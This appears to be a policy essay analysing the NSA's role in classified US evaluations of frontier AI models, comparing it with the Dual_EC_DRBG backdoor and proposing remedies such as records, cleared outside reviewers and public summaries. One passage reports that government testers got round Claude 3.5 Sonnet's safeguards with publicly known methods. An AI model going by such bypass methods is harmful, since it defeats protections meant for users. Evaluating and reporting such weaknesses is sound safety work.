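A designer who rigs a random number generator can read the traffic of every product that uses it, whereas a rigged AI evaluation would mislead people without giving anyone access to anything.

The NSA would therefore gain much less by cheating. It might overrate a model to get early access, but it can ask for access and has been doing so. A false evaluation would also go out of date quickly. Developers replace their best models within months, whereas Dual_EC_DRBG stayed in NIST's recommendations for eight years.

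If the NSA underrated a model's dangers, people would probably notice once attackers started using it. Overrating them is harder to detect, because when a developer holds back a harmless model, nobody sees that it could have been released safely.

The NSA's role in AI testing is also public. Anyone can read in the Federal Register that the agency's director decides which AI models are covered, and can take that into account when deciding how much to trust the decision. Readers of NIST's standard had no way of knowing that the NSA had designed Dual_EC_DRBG. The disclosure is an improvement, although it doesn't help much if the decision itself is never announced.

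Nobody has shown that the NSA, NIST or anyone else in the US government has tampered with an AI evaluation. The case against Dual_EC_DRBG rests on emails, committee records, leaked documents and a design with an obvious place for a backdoor, and there is no similar evidence of tampering with AI evaluations.

Ordinary failures are more likely. For example, the NSA's testers might find that a model is unusually good at attacking the software that runs hospitals. Under the order, officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate", but they don't have to tell the hospitals. They might have a good reason for staying silent, as IBM and the NSA did when they kept quiet about the attack they had designed the S-boxes to resist, but the hospitals would be just as unprepared.

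The threshold could also be a bad one by accident. Suppose the benchmark had 41 tasks, the same number as ExploitBench, and a model counted as covered if it completed at least 21. A model that succeeds at half of all such tasks in the long run would usually complete between 14 and 27 of any particular 41, and would have an even chance of being covered. If the testers used 400 tasks, its score would usually fall between 45% and 55%, and a threshold of 60% would reliably exclude it. A threshold of 50% would still give it about an even chance of being covered.

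AI 800-3, one of NIST's papers on AI evaluation, recommends that testers state the statistical model behind their results, which would expose problems like this one. When a benchmark is secret, only people with clearances can ask about such problems.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson needed only the published standard and some ordinary computing to show that Dual_EC_DRBG could hide a backdoor. To repeat one of the NSA's AI tests, an outsider would need the tasks, the scoring rules and probably a version of the model with weakened safeguards. The developer has the model but may not have the tasks or the scoring rules. Independent researchers can run their own tests on a released model, but they can't tell whether the NSA reached a different answer. Christopher Koopman, quoted in Breaking Defense, complained that companies can't "see or contest" the benchmark. An agency that tampered with an AI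 test would therefore be much less likely to get caught than one that tampered with a cipher, though it would also gain less.

### The value of the NSA's help

If the NBS had refused to deal with the NSA in the 1970s, DES might have had a longer key, but it might also have had weaker S-boxes. No academic at the time could have replaced the NSA's advice. People who want to keep the NSA out of AI testing have to explain who would give equivalent advice now.

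AI developers want the government's help. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, told the White House that the government has expertise on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons "that does not exist outside of government". That expertise is a good reason for AI companies to work with security agencies, though for nuclear weapons the relevant agency is the Energy Department, not the NSA. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) also published a favourable reaction to the order, in which Brianna Rosen, its research director for frontier security, counted the classified benchmarks among "important steps toward a more systematic approach".

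Others think the NSA should have more access than the order gives it. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* estimates that in early 2026 the models AI companies used internally were about two months ahead of those they had released. The order asks for access before a developer shares a model with outside partners, so a company could use a stronger model internally for months without the government knowing. The think tank suggests extending the voluntary framework to cover internal models, requiring companies to hand them over, or having companies report on them, perhaps monthly.

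The discoveries about encryption support the think tank's concern, since OpenAI and Anthropic made them with unreleased models. But the companies reported them voluntarily. The think tank also lists CAISI among the proposed recipients of the monthly reports, so its proposal doesn't depend on informing only the NSA.

Even a civilian test needs some secrecy. Max Fenkell, who runs Scale's government relations, told FedScoop that the company withheld the DualChem data so that no model would have seen the questions before. But Scale still announced how many questions there were, what they were about, who had checked them and roughly how well the models did. The NSA's benchmark contains more dangerous material, so some of the same facts about it might have to stay secret, but there is no obvious reason to withhold all of them.

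### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's experience seems to show that a testing body can be close to a signals intelligence agency and still do its job well. According to Transformer, the AI Security Institute has had an interim director from GCHQ and works with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre. GCHQ has the same dual mission as the NSA, yet the institute regularly finds weaknesses in American models.

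This is good evidence that a testing body can work with an intelligence agency without being ruined, but much weaker evidence for the American arrangement. The British institute belongs to the science ministry, has its own large technical staff, and does the testing itself. GCHQ supplies people and advice, whereas under the American arrangement the NSA's director makes the final decision on covered models. The British institute resembles NIST in its better years, when NIST took the NSA's advice on AES but ran the competition and chose the winner.

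Outsiders also cannot tell what the institute leaves out. The developers' reports include only the weaknesses that the developers agreed to publish, and outsiders don't know what the institute has told GCHQ privately. The institute is also only about three years old, and three years after NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG, most cryptographers had stopped thinking about it.

### Experts, and the power to refuse advice

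Hiring more experts would address the failure that NIST's staff found easiest to admit, their inability to judge the NSA's mathematics. NIST more than tripled its number of cryptographers after the scandal and has since run a successful post-quantum competition, though outside researchers did much of that work. But expertise has limits. By 2006 NIST's staff knew that the generator might contain a backdoor and that its output was biased, and they approved it anyway.

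Experts are also expensive, because AI companies pay far more than the government does. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, has proposed one solution in *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. The Commerce Department would sponsor a research centre outside the civil service, with some of the flexibility of a private organisation. This would give the civilian side its own source of expertise, but the laboratory would take years to build.

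Expertise does little good unless somebody can act on it. NIST has always had the legal power to reject the NSA's advice on encryption, so its adoption of Dual_EC_DRBG is strong evidence that this power isn't enough by itself. ISO's members used their power to reject the NSA's ciphers Simon and Speck, but they had other ciphers to fall back on and didn't work with the NSA every month. They may also have rejected two good ciphers, a risk that comes with the power to reject advice.

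With covered models, NIST has no chance to refuse, because the NSA's director does not have to consult it. The president could change the order to require the director to get NIST's agreement, or at least to answer its objections in writing. Requiring agreement would risk deadlock during a review that may last only 30 days. Written answers would take very little work and would leave a record that an inspector or a congressional committee could read later.

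### Records and outside reviewers

NIST now records who designed each algorithm. Readers of the Dual_EC_DRBG standard could not find out who had designed that one. The best evidence that such records matter comes from ISO, where delegates knew that Simon and Speck came from the NSA and so demanded an explanation that nobody had demanded for Dual_EC_DRBG.

An AI test needs a longer record, which should identify who wrote the tasks, which version of the model the testers used, whether its safeguards were on, how many attempts it had, and who last changed the threshold. Much of this could be classified and still be useful, because an auditor could check years later whether the NSA had treated two companies alike. Good testers keep most of these records anyway, so the requirement would add little work. However, the record is only as honest as the people who write it. The statement that the Dual_EC_DRBG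 constants were generated "in a secure, classified way" was also a record of provenance, of a sort.

Outside reviewers with clearances could examine the test itself. In an earlier review, of Skipjack in 1993, the reviewers had little time, and the first serious flaw turned up in a part of the system their report did not cover. The cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's results on lattices in 2026 had two weeks, but anyone could check their conclusions once Anthropic published the papers. The public could not check a review of the classified benchmark in this way, so the reviewers' independence would matter more.

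*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu for the Federation of American Scientists, makes a detailed proposal of this kind, in which the Defense Department would appoint several federally funded research centres to assess the evaluations. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, are private organisations that work almost entirely for the government. They already have secure buildings and cleared staff. They don't depend on money from AI developers, so they have no financial reason to keep a model off the list. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

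These centres would probably catch technical mistakes, such as a benchmark with too few tasks, but they would be less reliable at resisting the NSA. Their contracts come from the Defense Department, to which the NSA belongs. Liu rightly counts their existing relationships with the agencies that run the benchmark as an advantage, but a centre that wants its contract renewed also has a reason to soften its criticism. Adding a university cryptographer or a security researcher with no defence contracts would help. Liu concedes that another assessor would take time and money, but considers both manageable. As of October 2026 this was only a proposal.

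### Public summaries

The most direct remedy for withheld findings is to publish summaries, which the US institute used to do. In November 2024 it published a test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a month later one of OpenAI's o1. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) describes both. Testers had got round Claude's safeguards using methods that were already public, so reporting this gave users important information while revealing very little to attackers.

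Brookings also points to NIST's tests of face recognition, which are a closer precedent for AI testing than any cryptographic standard. Since 2017, developers have voluntarily submitted their algorithms, and NIST has ranked them by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and racial backgrounds. Buyers can use the rankings to compare products. Face recognition is an easier subject because publishing error rates doesn't help anyone attack a power station, as publishing some AI test results might.

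CAISI still publishes reports on Chinese models, but not summaries of tests on American ones. The Associated Press therefore went too far when it wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, sets out a minimum for the covered models. The government would publish each year how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. It would also announce promptly when a review led to restrictions, and give a reason. De Mooy would let developers appeal to another part of the government, and their models would go ahead by default if the time for review ran out.

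De Mooy also wants the government to publish the threshold in some form, as it did with encryption. For decades, US export rules publicly stated which key lengths needed a licence, while officials kept their assessment methods secret. An AI rule could start from the amount of computing used in training. The previous federal threshold was 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's is 10²⁵. Developers can work out how much computing they will use before training begins, but they can also improve a finished model without adding much to the total. De Mooy would therefore use the figure only to decide which models need proper testing.

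The export rules also show a drawback of published thresholds, which is that companies can design products to fall just within them. In the 1990s American companies sold foreign customers software with 40-bit keys because the rules allowed it, and those keys took 65,536 times less work to search than the 56-bit keys of DES. AI developers might likewise aim to score just below a published threshold. The government could reduce this risk by publishing the kinds of ability that matter, such as breaking into a defended network without human help, and keeping the exact tests and scores secret.

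Summaries might also discourage companies from taking part. The framework is voluntary, and a company that expects a bad public report could decline to hand over its model early. Yearly totals that don't name companies would avoid most of this problem, though they would be less useful to buyers.

### Who sets the threshold, and who applies it

The Federation of American Scientists reads the order as giving the NSA's director the job of both setting the threshold and deciding which models pass it, though the order's unclear wording allows other readings. If the Federation's reading is right, the director has a freedom that the NSA also had with Dual_EC_DRBG. The NSA designed that generator, supplied the points and then advised NIST that the bias needed no repair, and nobody with an equal say could overrule it.

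AES is the best evidence that separating such roles works. Two Belgians designed the cipher, their rivals attacked it, the NSA gave its opinion, and NIST made the final choice. Each had good reasons to look for mistakes the others might have made.

The NSA is well placed to write AI tests because it knows which attacks work. Choosing the threshold also requires weighing the danger of releasing a model early against the harm of keeping it from people who would use it to repair their systems, and codebreakers have no special skill at that. A civilian body could set the threshold after hearing the NSA's advice, and the NSA could then run the tests. But the civilian body would need cleared staff who understood the tests, and CAISI would find it hard to spare them.

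The order also leaves open who gets early access. According to De Mooy, about 100 organisations have been approved, and the government has published no criteria for choosing them. Liu proposes that NIST write and publish the criteria after consulting the NSA and CISA. This part of the proposal would be relatively easy to carry out, because a bank, for example, can prove that it runs important systems and protects them well without seeing anything secret.

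### The bills, and where CAISI belongs

Congress is considering a bill that would establish the centre in law, so that a president or Commerce Secretary could not close it on their own. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) on 18 June with sponsors from both parties. A week later the House Science Committee voted 29–0 to send it to the full House, which had still not voted on it in July. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

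The bill would raise the centre's funding to $20 million. According to Transformer, some members wanted much more, but a procedural rule kept them below a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI thought the extra money would let the centre do its current work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also drafted a larger bill, the Great American AI Act. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would give the centre $300 million over three years and let it pay technical experts more than the usual government limits. That would ease its staff shortage considerably. But the draft would also override state AI laws, a step most Democrats opposed. As of July, its sponsors had not formally introduced it and were trying to pass parts of it separately. Transformer wrote that the full bill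 had almost no chance in this Congress.

Both proposals could lead to CAISI leaving NIST. The smaller bill only orders a study of whether to move it to another Commerce office or make it a separate agency within the department. The larger draft would move the centre elsewhere in Commerce and have it license private auditors of AI companies. Some members have discussed the Energy, State or Defense Departments instead, because they worry that Commerce's task of promoting business could conflict with testing companies' products honestly. In July, Transformer did not expect a move soon.

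The encryption cases suggest that where the centre moves matters more than whether it moves. A separate agency within Commerce could have its own budget and still be civilian, but it would lose NIST's habit of publishing drafts and answering comments unless the law required the practice. The Energy Department has secret laboratories and powerful computers, and unlike the NSA it doesn't collect the world's communications. At the Defense Department, the centre would be in the same organisation as the NSA, so foreign users would have little reason to treat its findings as a second opinion. None of these moves alone would change the order, which gives the NSA's director the power to decide which models are covered.

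While Congress discusses the centre's legal home, the White House is taking charge of its leadership. In October The Information reported that the administration planned to have three senior CAISI officials report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with Commerce, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

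Some people argue that this could bring the centre more attention and money, according to the Associated Press report on ABC News. It could also give the centre's experts a say in the NSA's decisions that they don't have now, since the NSA's director must consult both Kratsios and Cairncross about covered models. But Cairncross is one of the officials who reportedly told the centre to stop publishing, and its staff would now need his support to disagree with the NSA in public.
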